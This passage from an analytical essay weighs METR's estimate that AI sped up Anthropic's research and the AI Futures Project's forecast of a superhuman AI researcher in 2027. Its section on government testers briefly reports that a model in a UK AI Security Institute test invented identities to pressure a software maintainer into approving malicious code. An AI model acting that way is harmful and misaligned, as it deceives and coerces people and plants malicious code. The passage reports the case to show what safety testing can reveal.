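| Overall acceleration | Improvement in methods | Increase in researchers' work |
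|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3, so its estimate is compatible with anything from 2.6 to 25. The staff's figure of 12 falls inside that range, but so would most other guesses.

### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

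METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving but did not publish a forecast for future models. Five days later, the AI Futures Project published a forecast about what it calls a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's findings into a 1.7-times acceleration due to AI, then made several projections. The 1.7 figure is about what one gets by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

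| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgment at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the extra speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
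| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own earlier model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | Median of February 2027 |

The last projection moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026. The authors settled on 2027 as the likely date, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's assessment as their biggest source of evidence.

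The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on information from one company and two use employees' estimates of their own speed. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, or its staff are exaggerating, several of the projections will be wrong together. Todd also got a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures, but this adds little because the data are the same.

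Selecting runs from the earlier model has a further problem. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's figure is too high. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to publish such an estimate if the acceleration really was that large. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% should then have raised it to only about 29% (odds of 4 to 96, multiplied by ten, are 40 to 96).

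The authors evidently no longer trusted the model much, and they looked for reasons it had failed, though they called this analysis highly preliminary. Abandoning a failed model is sensible, but using it to predict February 2027 is harder to justify, because the few runs that remain after the selection were very unlikely under the model.

METR's own caveats provide the other main objections:

- The acceleration may be limited to tasks with answers that are easy to grade. Human researchers also have to choose which questions are worth asking, and benchmarks say little about that.
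- With models from all developers included, the acceleration is 1.4 times. If AI caused 80% of it, the AI-driven part is only about 1.3 times, much less than the 1.7 that the forecasts assume.
- Keeping up a doubled pace may itself be difficult. Cotra points out that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to give researchers more and more help just to stop progress from slowing again.

Google DeepMind's report of no significant acceleration is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's experience applies to every lab. But it is weak evidence against a forecast that comes true if any one company meets it.

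Mowshowitz made almost the opposite objection, that the findings should not have surprised anyone. People inside the labs had been warning loudly that progress was speeding up, and he thought anyone who changed their mind a lot in November had made a mistake earlier. But some well-informed outsiders had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

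If METR's estimate is right, these forecasters lacked information that Anthropic's staff had, and access brought them closer to the truth. But how far they changed their minds can't show whether their forecasts improved. Capable people reading the same persuasive and partly hidden evidence could all have moved too far.

#### When anyone will be able to tell

Nobody can score the 2027 forecast until the end of that year, and scoring it may be difficult even then. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside a lab for months before the public heard of it. The definition also depends on which of two imaginary teams a company would prefer, so people may disagree about whether such a researcher exists. If governments or labs slow AI development, the forecast's condition will not hold, so it cannot be scored.

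Anthropic's index could provide an earlier check. Between October 2026 and October 2027, the company will make another two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the doubled pace lasts, but about one year's worth if the past year was mostly a single jump. METR warns that models are already getting close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, so the result may be hard to interpret.

METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics, and these may be the best test of whether privileged access improves accuracy. If Anthropic let METR publish them once that model was out, anyone could compare them with the results. They cover only one lab and a short period, but they are numerical forecasts by people with full access, and almost nobody outside a lab has been able to score such forecasts.

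### Government testers

Government testers in the UK and the US also see models before the public does. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Such tests can reveal dangerous behaviour that a company's benchmark scores would miss. But they don't require the lab to share its staffing figures, compute budget or internal forecasts, which METR needed to estimate the pace of progress.

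Even access to the models depends on the labs' continued cooperation. Neither country's testers seem to publish dated forecasts with probabilities. They may give such forecasts to ministers and officials in private, but outsiders have no record by which to judge their accuracy.
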